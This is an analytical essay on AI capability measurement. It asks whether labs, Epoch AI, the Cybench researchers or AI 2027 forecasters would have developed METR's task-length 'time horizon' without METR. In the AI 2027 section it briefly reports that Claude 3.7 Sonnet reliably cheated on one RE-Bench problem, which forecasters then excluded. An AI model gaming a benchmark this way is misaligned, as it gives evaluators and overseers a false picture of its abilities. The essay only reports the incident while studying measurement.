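In some ways OpenAI was better placed than METR to build the measure properly. It presumably kept copies of the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, for which METR had to use substitutes. It could also organise human work on a large scale, having collected about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 problems, although solving a problem takes much longer than reviewing it.

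OpenAI also had some motive. In August 2024, it wrote that it was developing metrics to "track, evaluate, and forecast" how well models act autonomously, and METR's trend line is useful for that kind of forecast.

For most of a lab's other purposes, though, a simpler number is enough. A percentage shows engineers which of two versions of a model is better. A safety policy needs a pass mark. Customers want to know whether the model can do their work and what it costs. A series of measurements going back to GPT-2 doesn't help with any of this. To make the series useful to outsiders, a lab would also have to test its rivals' models, and might have to announce that one of them was ahead of its own.

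The labs have had a stronger motive since METR's chart became famous. A profile of METR in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". It gives no examples, so this may be more the reporter's impression than a documented contest. But OpenAI included METR's time horizon for GPT-5 in that model's system card, the safety document released with it. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal" in a 2025 letter that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*.

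This kind of competition can't explain why a lab would have built the measure. A high score on METR's chart helps a lab because its rivals have scores there too and people already follow the chart. A lab that invented its own scale in 2024 would have been the only lab with a score on it.

The labs are more likely to have built the measure in the case where METR never existed, because some of its staff might have worked for them instead. Beth Barnes, for example, worked in safety research at OpenAI before she led METR, according to The Indian Express. With people like her on its staff in 2024, OpenAI would probably have made the measurement, though it might not have published the result.

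### Why run time is a different quantity

Labs can also describe an AI's work in hours more easily, by reporting how long the AI ran. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had seen the model keep working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR then put the model's 50% time horizon at just under two hours.

Both figures can be right. Suppose a skilled programmer needs two hours to add a feature to a website. One agent adds it in ten minutes. Another takes five hours because it keeps making mistakes and starting again. The task length is two hours in both cases, because that is how long the programmer needs. But the second, worse agent's run time is thirty times as long as the first one's. A third agent that works all night and fails has a longer run time than either.

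OpenAI publishes both kinds of figure, and they have grown at very different rates. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on how its own researchers use AI, counts run time in agent-workdays of eight running hours each. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

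That is about 46 hours of run time in a day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. The 46 hours could be two 23-hour jobs or 46 one-hour jobs, and the total includes jobs that failed. So an elevenfold rise in run time could mean that researchers gave agents longer tasks, or only that they started more agents.

A lab can read an agent's run time from its logs without paying anyone to do the tasks. Without METR, run time might well have been the first measure in hours that the public heard about. It would have been easy to remember and would have risen quickly, but it would not have shown how much human work an AI could complete.

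### What the labs have measured since

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is a good test of whether labs were heading towards METR's measure. OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts then compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. OpenAI had human completion times for a much wider range of work than METR did, and METR's paper had been out for six months. But GDPval's headline figure was how often the experts judged the AI's work to be at least as good as the human's. This was reasonable because professional work often has no right answer that a program can check. The choice also shows that a lab could have human completion times, know about METR's measure, and still prefer a percentage.

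In November 2025, Anthropic published Claude's estimates of how long the tasks in its conversations with users would have taken a person without AI. The estimates describe the work people bring to Claude, not the longest work it can do. Someone who has learned that Claude can't manage a two-day project will stop asking for one or divide it into smaller requests.

The closest thing to a lab's own time-horizon series is in OpenAI's September 2026 report. OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers gave to agents by how long it estimated they would take a human. It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success generally rose across several of these groups. But in the last six months, humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours.

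*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November update to the report, gave exact figures. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI does not convert these percentages into a time horizon, but we can estimate one roughly with METR's formula. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is about 5.7 hours. The logistic function σ gives 46% when its argument is −0.16 and 35% when it is −0.62, so in October one doubling of task length lowered the argument by 0.46. Success is 50% when the argument is zero, which corresponds to a task about a third of a doubling shorter than 2.8 hours, so the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. The same steps give about 50 minutes for March.

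| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's 143 days for 2024 models. The 80% horizons are much less certain, because they extend a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, who worked from the full charts, reached a similar value for OpenAI's 80% horizon, 16 minutes, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The exact match is partly luck, since Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He also found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation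 of METR's chart would predict.

According to Naam, Google DeepMind released a chart like OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model, though it covered only one period. He reads it as showing an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

These horizons are far shorter than METR's. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict their 80% horizons on METR's tasks, and the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap arises because the same work takes METR's contractors longer than it takes someone who knows the code, so it counts as a longer task for METR. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically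 valuable tasks.

The labs' figures also depend on which tasks people choose to delegate, a problem METR mostly avoids by giving every model in an edition the same suite of tasks. OpenAI's researchers can delegate different work as the agents improve, and Infobae reports OpenAI's own warning that this may explain part of the rise in success. The bias could also go the other way if researchers start to delegate harder work of the same length. So OpenAI's chart is better evidence of how useful agents are to its staff than of how quickly the models improved.

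### Did the labs copy METR?

All of these in-house figures appeared after METR's paper, so the labs may have arrived at them independently or taken the idea from METR.

There is a good case that OpenAI would have measured agents by task length without METR. Its September 2026 chart has the same basic design as its August 2024 plot for GPT-4o. Both show success rates for tasks grouped by estimated human time, but the later chart covers real work and tracks the results month by month. OpenAI also had a practical reason to sort tasks by length. Without some control for difficulty, agents' success rate could fall because researchers trusted them with harder work, and human time is an obvious control. Altman and Ngo had both described AI in terms of human task time while at OpenAI. In the September report, OpenAI credits Epoch AI with the scheme it uses to classify types of research work but doesn't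 mention METR.

Other details suggest METR's influence. The caption of one September chart describes its groups of tasks as a breakdown by "time horizon", which is METR's term, although OpenAI applies it to the tasks and METR applies it to the model. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says AI for software engineering has gone from tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, which closely matches the range of METR's original series. Altman had talked about moving from seconds to hours before METR measured anything, so OpenAI could have written that sentence without METR, but by then METR had supplied evidence for it.

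OpenAI adopts outside measures it finds useful. It tracks its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If it borrowed Epoch AI's index, it could easily have borrowed METR's way of describing progress too.

METR's influence probably explains only part of OpenAI's use of the measure. OpenAI was sorting tasks by how long they take humans before METR's paper, and it would have had reason to continue once its agents were doing much of its research work. METR more likely influenced the decision to present the results to the public as a story about growing task length, since it had already taught the public to read progress that way.

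OpenAI published its chart in September 2026, about eighteen months after METR's announcement. If OpenAI would have published on the same date without METR, the public would have waited at most about eighteen months longer for a chart of one lab's success by task length. The delay could have been longer if METR's success persuaded OpenAI to publish. The chart would still not have met the stricter standard for a comparable measure, which requires one figure per model for several developers. OpenAI and Google each draw tasks from their own researchers' work, so neither company's chart can show whose models are ahead.

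## Were Epoch AI and other outside groups close to the same measure?

As an outside group that collected test results for models from many developers, Epoch AI was well placed to compare rival companies' models. Its Direct Approach of 2023 already involved a kind of length. In computer security, Stanford researchers were rating tasks by how long people took to solve them.

### How long can a model pass for human?

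*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the Direct Approach, which assumes that if a judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The computation needed to train such a model is then an upper limit on the computation needed to automate the work. The true requirement may be lower, since a model can be very good at the board game Go without playing like a person.

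Their central quantity, k-performance, is the average amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably telling the model from a human expert. They count output in moves for chess and in tokens for writing. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell that the opponent is a machine, the machine probably plays at about grandmaster level, because most games end sooner.

Barnett and Besiroglu estimated this without testing any judges. Developers train language models to predict the next token, and the average error, called the loss, falls predictably as they use more computation. It can't fall below a certain floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between the loss and the floor measures how much evidence each token gives a judge, on average. For a judge who starts out undecided and stops when 90% sure, the calculation comes to roughly

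k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, and s is the amount of text a human judge needs divided by the amount an ideal judge would need.

If the gap is 0.2 and s is 50, k is 440 tokens, or about 330 words. Cutting the gap to 0.02 raises k to 4,400 tokens, nearly the length of a scientific paper. Under the scaling law that Epoch used, that tenfold increase in length takes about three million times as much computation.

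The chart shows length rising with computation, from a tweet to a blog post, a scientific manuscript and a book. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the goal as imitating people "over a long time horizon". But k is the length of the text, not how long the work behind it took. A paper of 5,600 tokens may report a year of experiments, while someone could write a diary entry of the same length in a day. The chart also comes from training loss, not from tests of whether models could finish a job, so it shows the length of text over which a model should pass for human if the theory is right.

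Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a forecast that people could test along the way, and complained that forecasts like Cotra's covered only human-level AI, with no intermediate milestones. But their own milestones needed human data, which Epoch AI didn't have. Epoch's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which used the method to forecast dates, relied partly on an internal poll to set s and described s as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Epoch also polled staff on how long the imitation would have to last for AI to be transformative, and got an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

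The 2023 paper proposed an experiment to measure s, in which people would try to tell a model's output from a human's. So if Epoch had paid for human data then, it would probably have paid people to judge text rather than complete timed tasks.

### An index built from other people's tests

Epoch's later work moved from task length to benchmark scores. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch published a study of how predictable those scores are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites the study for finding that scores roughly follow an S-curve over time and with more computation, and for warning that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part of the curve.

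A single benchmark is therefore useful for only a short time. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, so it can't show that GPT-2 is better. WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, can't show that o3 is better than o1 either, because both would get nearly everything right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch launched in late 2025, gets around this by linking many benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, some from Epoch's own tests and some from outside sources. That covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They assumed that every score follows one formula:

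score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the same logistic function METR uses. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Epoch infers C, D and α from the scores alone. Suppose α is 2 for two benchmarks, X and Y. An old model scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on X, which puts it one unit higher, because σ(2) is 0.88. The newer model scores 50% on Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. The latest model scores 88% on Y, so it is one unit above Y and two units above the old model, although those two models were never scored on the same benchmark. In practice, a computer takes a few seconds to adjust all the values together until the formula fits the recorded scores as closely as possible.

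METR's formula has almost the same form, but it uses the logarithm of human working time where Epoch's uses D. This difference accounts for most of the others in what people can learn from the two measures.

Epoch's scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and it warns that they are meaningless by themselves. METR avoids this problem because human completion times supply its unit. It can also give a length to a task that no model has completed, whereas Epoch can only guess at the difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think they have probably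 overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

In return, Epoch can include any benchmark with scores between 0 and 1, in maths, coding or anything else, at very little cost, because it doesn't have to pay people to do the tasks. It also doesn't need to assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Fithian found that this was barely true for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

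The index still depends on which benchmarks are available. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would roughly double that benchmark's weight without changing any questions. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

Epoch can detect changes in the pace of progress without timing people on tasks. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. So even without METR, people could have seen by late 2025 that progress had probably sped up. They would have had to be cautious, because the method also found an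 acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

### What METR's data added to the index

Ho and colleagues had trouble saying what their scores meant. GPT-5 scored about 2.6, on a scale with no obvious unit. They suggested comparing gaps between familiar models, so that o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. But they conceded that this doesn't show which tasks a model two jumps ahead of today's could do. Their alternative was to convert the scores into METR's time horizons.

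They took the models that METR had measured, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the line on the rest. In the December 2025 paper, they report an R² of 0.85, which means that the index accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Their conversion is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and the answer comes out in minutes. For three models whose METR horizons have come up already, it gives:

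| Model | Epoch capability score | Horizon from the conversion | Horizon METR measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

This is a fairly good match, although Ho and colleagues may have used some of these models to fit the line.

The 0.85 is also easier to achieve than it looks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that METR's series runs from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and that models released so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. FrontierMath scores alone gave an R² of 0.97, but that comparison covered only about ten models. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62.

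SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its scores predicted METR's horizons worse than guessing the average would have. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI could have got METR's result from SWE-bench Verified, but it isn't a direct test, because Ho and colleagues used each model's overall score and not the time estimates for individual problems.

Some of the agreement may also come from a fault both measures share. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the same measurement artefact could explain why both Epoch's index and METR's horizon accelerated in 2024.

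Anthropic's system cards include a version of Epoch's index that uses Epoch's method and adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. A later comparison, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, reads the values off Anthropic's chart and reports an even closer fit, with an R² above 0.99 against the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. It then predicts from this fit that Claude Opus 4.7 has a horizon of 18.8 hours. OpenAI also has an internal version of the index, so at least two leading labs now use Epoch's method, but this comparison still used METR's hours to explain what Anthropic's scores meant.

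These correlations show that the two measures mostly agree about which models are better, but not that Epoch could have produced a figure in hours without METR. Both constants in the conversion come from METR's data. Ho and colleagues also needed METR's data to convert the best models' gain of 0.55 units a year, which comes from Epoch's own data, into a doubling time of four to five months.

Readers can also easily mistake the unit in a conversion like this. Ho and colleagues project a score of around 4.4 for October 2028 and describe it as a time horizon of 17 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for that score, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks therefore seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, though the match is only rough. Anyone who read them as working weeks would think the forecast was much more modest than it is.

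### Was Epoch heading for task length?

In May 2025, two months after METR's announcement, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why so many short tasks still needed people if the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Billions of people still write emails, for example, though most emails take less than an hour to write.

Ho thought the most important reason was probably that METR had measured software tasks, and that horizons in other kinds of work could differ by many orders of magnitude. He borrowed Besiroglu's example of chess, where a similar chart would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, suggests a short horizon instead. People score about 73% on it and take a median of 112 seconds per task, but the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%.

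Many jobs also need a success rate well above 50%. Ho extended METR's curve to a 99% success rate and found that a one-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to less than a minute. Ord's half-life formula, whose curve has a different shape, gives 52 seconds. Ho acknowledged that he didn't know what success rate was right in general, and that METR's researchers consider estimates at such extreme rates unreliable.

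Ho's remaining reason was that METR's tasks come with nearly all the context a person needs, whereas a reply to one of his emails might depend on an earlier conversation or on what he wanted from a project. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that an AI able to do every one-second task could run the economy, even though people can in principle divide long tasks into short ones.

Ho still accepted that METR had found exponential improvement on software-type tasks, and he put more weight on the doubling time than on the horizon itself. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that he broadly agreed about domains, and that since publishing he had found that both the horizon and its growth rate varied a lot between them.

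If Epoch had been working on its own task-length measure, Ho's essay would have been a natural place to mention it. Instead, he treats the idea as METR's and examines it as an outsider. Later that year, he and his co-authors published their own measure and listed as an advantage that it assumes no relationship between task length and performance. Avoiding that assumption was a sensible response to the problems he raised in his essay, but it moved away from METR's measure.

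The discussion of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the same impression. One reader first took the index for "just a more vague version of the METR graph" but later decided it had many advantages. An Epoch employee, replying to another comment, said that METR's measure has a nice concrete interpretation but is narrower than the index. Epoch was looking for a way to make its index easier to interpret, and METR's time horizon was one candidate.

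Epoch has also used METR's work directly. Its *METR Time Horizons* republishes the series with figures from METR's own analysis. In its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the time horizon is one of four measures of capability, alongside the index.

So Epoch was moving toward a substitute for METR's measure. Its index meets the looser standard for a comparable measure, a single score that tracks progress over the years, and it arrived about seven months after METR's announcement. It doesn't meet the stricter standard because its scores aren't in a unit of human work. The index also originally went back only to 2023, because Epoch had few scores for older models, so it covered a much shorter period than METR's measure.

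Epoch would probably have built the index without METR. The method comes from exam scoring, the data came from benchmarks that others had built for their own purposes, and Epoch didn't use METR's results as an input at launch. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of the five authors worked there. It is harder to know how Epoch would have handled the missing unit without METR's to borrow. Human working time would have been an obvious option, but Epoch would have had to collect or find the timings.

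### The hackers' stopwatch

Hacking competitions were one place to find them. In August 2024, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 40 tasks from four competitions. Teams in these competitions race to find weaknesses in a program or server and use them to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag.

Other researchers had already used tasks like these to test AI, but they mostly measured difficulty in other ways. Some used the points that organisers assigned before the competition. OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) distinguished between high-school, university and professional competitions. Zhang and colleagues wanted an objective measure, so they used first solve time, the time it took the first team to solve a task. For their tasks, this ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

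They tested eight models, and none could solve a task without help if its first solve time was above 11 minutes. The hardest task had a first solve time 136 times as long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview each solved an 11-minute task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks overall, 7 of the 40. Most attempts at tasks of up to 11 minutes succeeded, so human time was a very good guide to which tasks the models could solve.

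This is much closer to METR's measure than anything Epoch produced. Seven months before METR's announcement, a university team had found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts where AI agents fail, and had summed up the models' ability in minutes. If the team had fitted METR's curve to its results, success would have dropped steeply around 11 minutes, and the better models' 50% horizon would probably have been near there.

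But Cybench's first solve time is the time taken by the fastest of many teams, while METR takes the geometric mean of the times of people who succeed. If three teams take one, two and four hours, Cybench counts a one-hour task and METR's method gives two hours. If a hundred more teams enter, the fastest time may fall a lot while the average hardly changes, so first solve times from different competitions are hard to compare. When GPT-4o solved a 52-minute task with hints that broke it into steps, Zhang and colleagues warned that the task came from a different competition from the others.

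The longest task solved is also a fragile statistic, because it can depend on one lucky success, and more attempts can only raise it. In another experiment with hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given three attempts at each task and a more flexible way to use the command line, solved a task with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. A time horizon uses all the successes and failures, so one result matters much less. The two measures are easy to confuse. Epoch's page on METR's series first describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, then gives the correct method further down.

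Cybench also did not measure how quickly the 11-minute limit was changing. All eight models it tested came out in 2024, and it compared them with each other, mainly in percentages.

Cybench matters to the counterfactual mainly because its human times were free. Competition organisers had already recorded them, whereas METR paid contractors for thousands of hours. By early 2025, anyone could have run older and newer models on the 40 tasks and plotted a time horizon for hacking, though it would have been noisy and limited to one specialised field.

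However, having tasks with human times attached didn't automatically lead people to a time horizon. According to Kwa and colleagues, another group, led by Malcolm Murray, asked security experts to relate Cybench results to an AI's ability to develop malware on its own, which was a reasonable way to assess risk.

### How independent were these groups?

Epoch and the Cybench team shared people, ideas or money with METR's circle, which weakens their work as evidence that someone else would soon have built a similar measure. It would be strong evidence if they had never heard of METR.

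METR's paper thanks Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Direct Approach, and JS Denain, who later co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, for comments on a draft. It thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for more substantial feedback. Cotra, who also commented, worked at Open Philanthropy when she wrote about effective horizon length. Ho and colleagues thank Nate Rush, who co-wrote METR's paper. Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt gave feedback on both papers.

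The ideas also overlap. Epoch describes its Direct Approach forecast as most similar to the one by Cotra, whom METR also credits. Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding Cybench, while Google DeepMind sponsored Epoch's index.

How much this matters depends on which hypothetical world we consider. Suppose three groups each have a 30% chance of producing a usable task-length measure within two years, given the funders and ideas that actually existed. If their chances are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

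This is roughly the right way to reason about the case without METR's paper. Removing the paper doesn't change the positions of Cotra, Epoch, Open Philanthropy and the Stanford team, so they still share the background that partly explains each group's 30% chance.

In the no-community case, the shared funders and ideas disappear. If all three groups depended on them completely, the probability falls from 66% to zero, and it would be zero with ten groups too. If only one group could have found other support, and would then have had a 10% chance, the probability is 10%. The number of parallel projects therefore matters little here compared with whether any of them could have gone ahead without those funders and ideas.

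Epoch never timed people, but its contact with METR also makes that harder to interpret. Besiroglu and Denain saw a draft of METR's paper, and someone who knows that a task-length measure is about to be published has less reason to build one. After publication, Epoch could copy METR's figures onto its own site. So Epoch might have timed people itself if METR hadn't written the paper.

Of these projects, Cybench would have had the best chance in the no-community case. Its team worked at a large university and could point to a 2023 US executive order that called for better tests of AI's hacking abilities, and the competition times were already available, so they could plausibly have found another funder. Epoch's statistical method wasn't tied to the community either, since METR's paper cites researchers who had applied item response theory to machine learning by 2019. But someone would still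 have had to take an interest in how the length of tasks AI can do changes from year to year. The Cybench team had better free human timings than almost anyone, and they used them instead to show how hard their benchmark was.

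## Would forecasters have used task length without METR's data?

Before 2025, AI forecasters mostly used training computation, benchmark scores or surveys. Cotra's report and Epoch AI's Direct Approach both used computation. Some forecasters extrapolated scores on individual benchmarks, which worked until models had nearly solved them. Others surveyed AI researchers and asked them to predict a date.

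Forecasters could have kept using all of these in 2025. But a forecast based on computation depends heavily on a guess about how much computation is enough, and a new model's results do little to confirm or correct that guess. METR's series gave forecasters something they could check every few months.

The best-known forecast to use task length is AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress to superhuman AI. The group published its model, inputs and later revisions, so we can see fairly well what METR's data contributed.

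### Extending the line

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The system must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The forecast came out in April 2025, weeks after METR's announcement, so work on the scenario had presumably begun before the chart was public. But Jurkovic worked at METR and may have known the results early.

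One of their two methods extends METR's trend. In its simplest form, this kind of forecast needs three numbers:

months = d × log₂(H / h)

Here h is today's time horizon, H is the horizon needed for the milestone, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours and the milestone is a working month of 167 hours. Then H/h is about 13.9, or 3.8 doublings, which would take about 27 months at a doubling time of seven months and about 15 months at four. METR's data can support either doubling time, and the choice moves the forecast date by about a year.

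Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the rates METR had reported for different periods and tasks. They had no measurement of H, so they guessed. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought the hardest real projects needed a horizon of about six months, but he doubted that METR's tasks represented those projects well, so he allowed for a much longer horizon on METR's scale.

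If each doubling took a steady 4.5 months, the horizon would grow from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings) by spring 2031. Lifland's median from this method was earlier, August 2027, mainly because the model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research and that the doublings might get faster. He gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the 16.3 doublings would take until about spring 2028. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon would pass any required length by the end of 2028.

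METR's data supported that assumption only weakly, because the evidence that task length had doubled faster since 2024 came from few models. The rest of the support was a judgement that, for people, two-month tasks are not much harder than one-month tasks, while two-day tasks are noticeably harder than one-day tasks.

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model in response to feedback. The median date he got by extending the horizon moved by 18 months, to February 2029, mostly because he accounted better for diminishing returns to research. None of the changes he listed came from new METR measurements. So METR's series supplied a starting point and a rate, but the date depended at least as much on choices that couldn't be based on that series.

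### Why dropping the horizon would not have removed METR

Lifland gave significantly more weight to the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. RE-Bench was useful to forecasters because METR had scored people on it after different numbers of hours. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts.

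Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They left out one because models could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They fitted an S-curve to the best scores over time. The curve predicted that AI would reach a score of 1.5, about the level of the best human, in 2026.

Such an AI would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to close each one. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

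| Gap | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) | Basis of Lifland's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 | METR's time horizon and its doubling time |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 11 | Trends across METR's tasks |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 18.3 | RE-Bench scores with and without repeated attempts |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 | Judgement |
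| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 | Judgement |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 | Trends in the price of AI |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 | Judgement |

Adding the medians shows roughly how much each gap matters, although the sum isn't the median of the total. The gap for longer tasks is about 42% of Lifland's sum and 17% of FutureSearch's.

Lifland's full simulation gave 18 months, and a simple calculation from his inputs comes close. At the logarithmic midpoints of his ranges, an AI that had saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours and would need to reach 89 hours, which is five doublings. At his central guess of three months per doubling, that would take 15 months.

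AI 2027 would therefore have relied on METR even without the time horizon. If METR had not published the time-horizon paper, the forecasters could still have started from RE-Bench and guessed the gap for longer tasks. They would have lost that starting point too if METR had never existed.

A reader objected in *Comments on AI 2027* that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal, but that the same thing could happen again.

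The forecasters also disagreed despite using the same METR data. With the RE-Bench method, Jurkovic's median was October 2027, Lifland's December 2028, and FutureSearch's January 2032. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch explains that it roughly agreed with the others about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. The four-year difference between its median and Jurkovic's comes mostly from the gaps, largely those for which METR had the least data.

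### How forecasters came to use other evidence

The AI Futures Project relied most openly on METR's series in the spring of 2026. By then, its new model used the time horizon to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

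Most of the reasons the forecasters listed came from METR. They had switched to Time Horizon 1.1, added newly measured models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, with Kokotajlo's falling from 5.5 months to 4. They acknowledged flaws in METR's trend but still called it the "best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

The last listed reason was Kokotajlo's own judgement: Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that removes 1.6 doublings and brings the forecast forward by a little over six months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so his impression of one model may account for a fair part of the change. The update also cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had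 reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

Four months later, the same forecasters had given the time horizon a smaller role. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for their model. They didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed strongly with others about how much the trend would speed up. They kept the time horizon as one of three methods, alongside revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI), and gave uplift the most weight.

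The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028, almost the same as the mid-2028 median he published in April using METR's horizon.

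This is probably the best evidence on whether the dates depended on METR's series. The forecasters replaced their main method, and their dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer. But he and his co-authors already knew what answer the time horizon gave when they chose the other inputs, and they admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Forecasters who had never seen METR's chart might have chosen different inputs.

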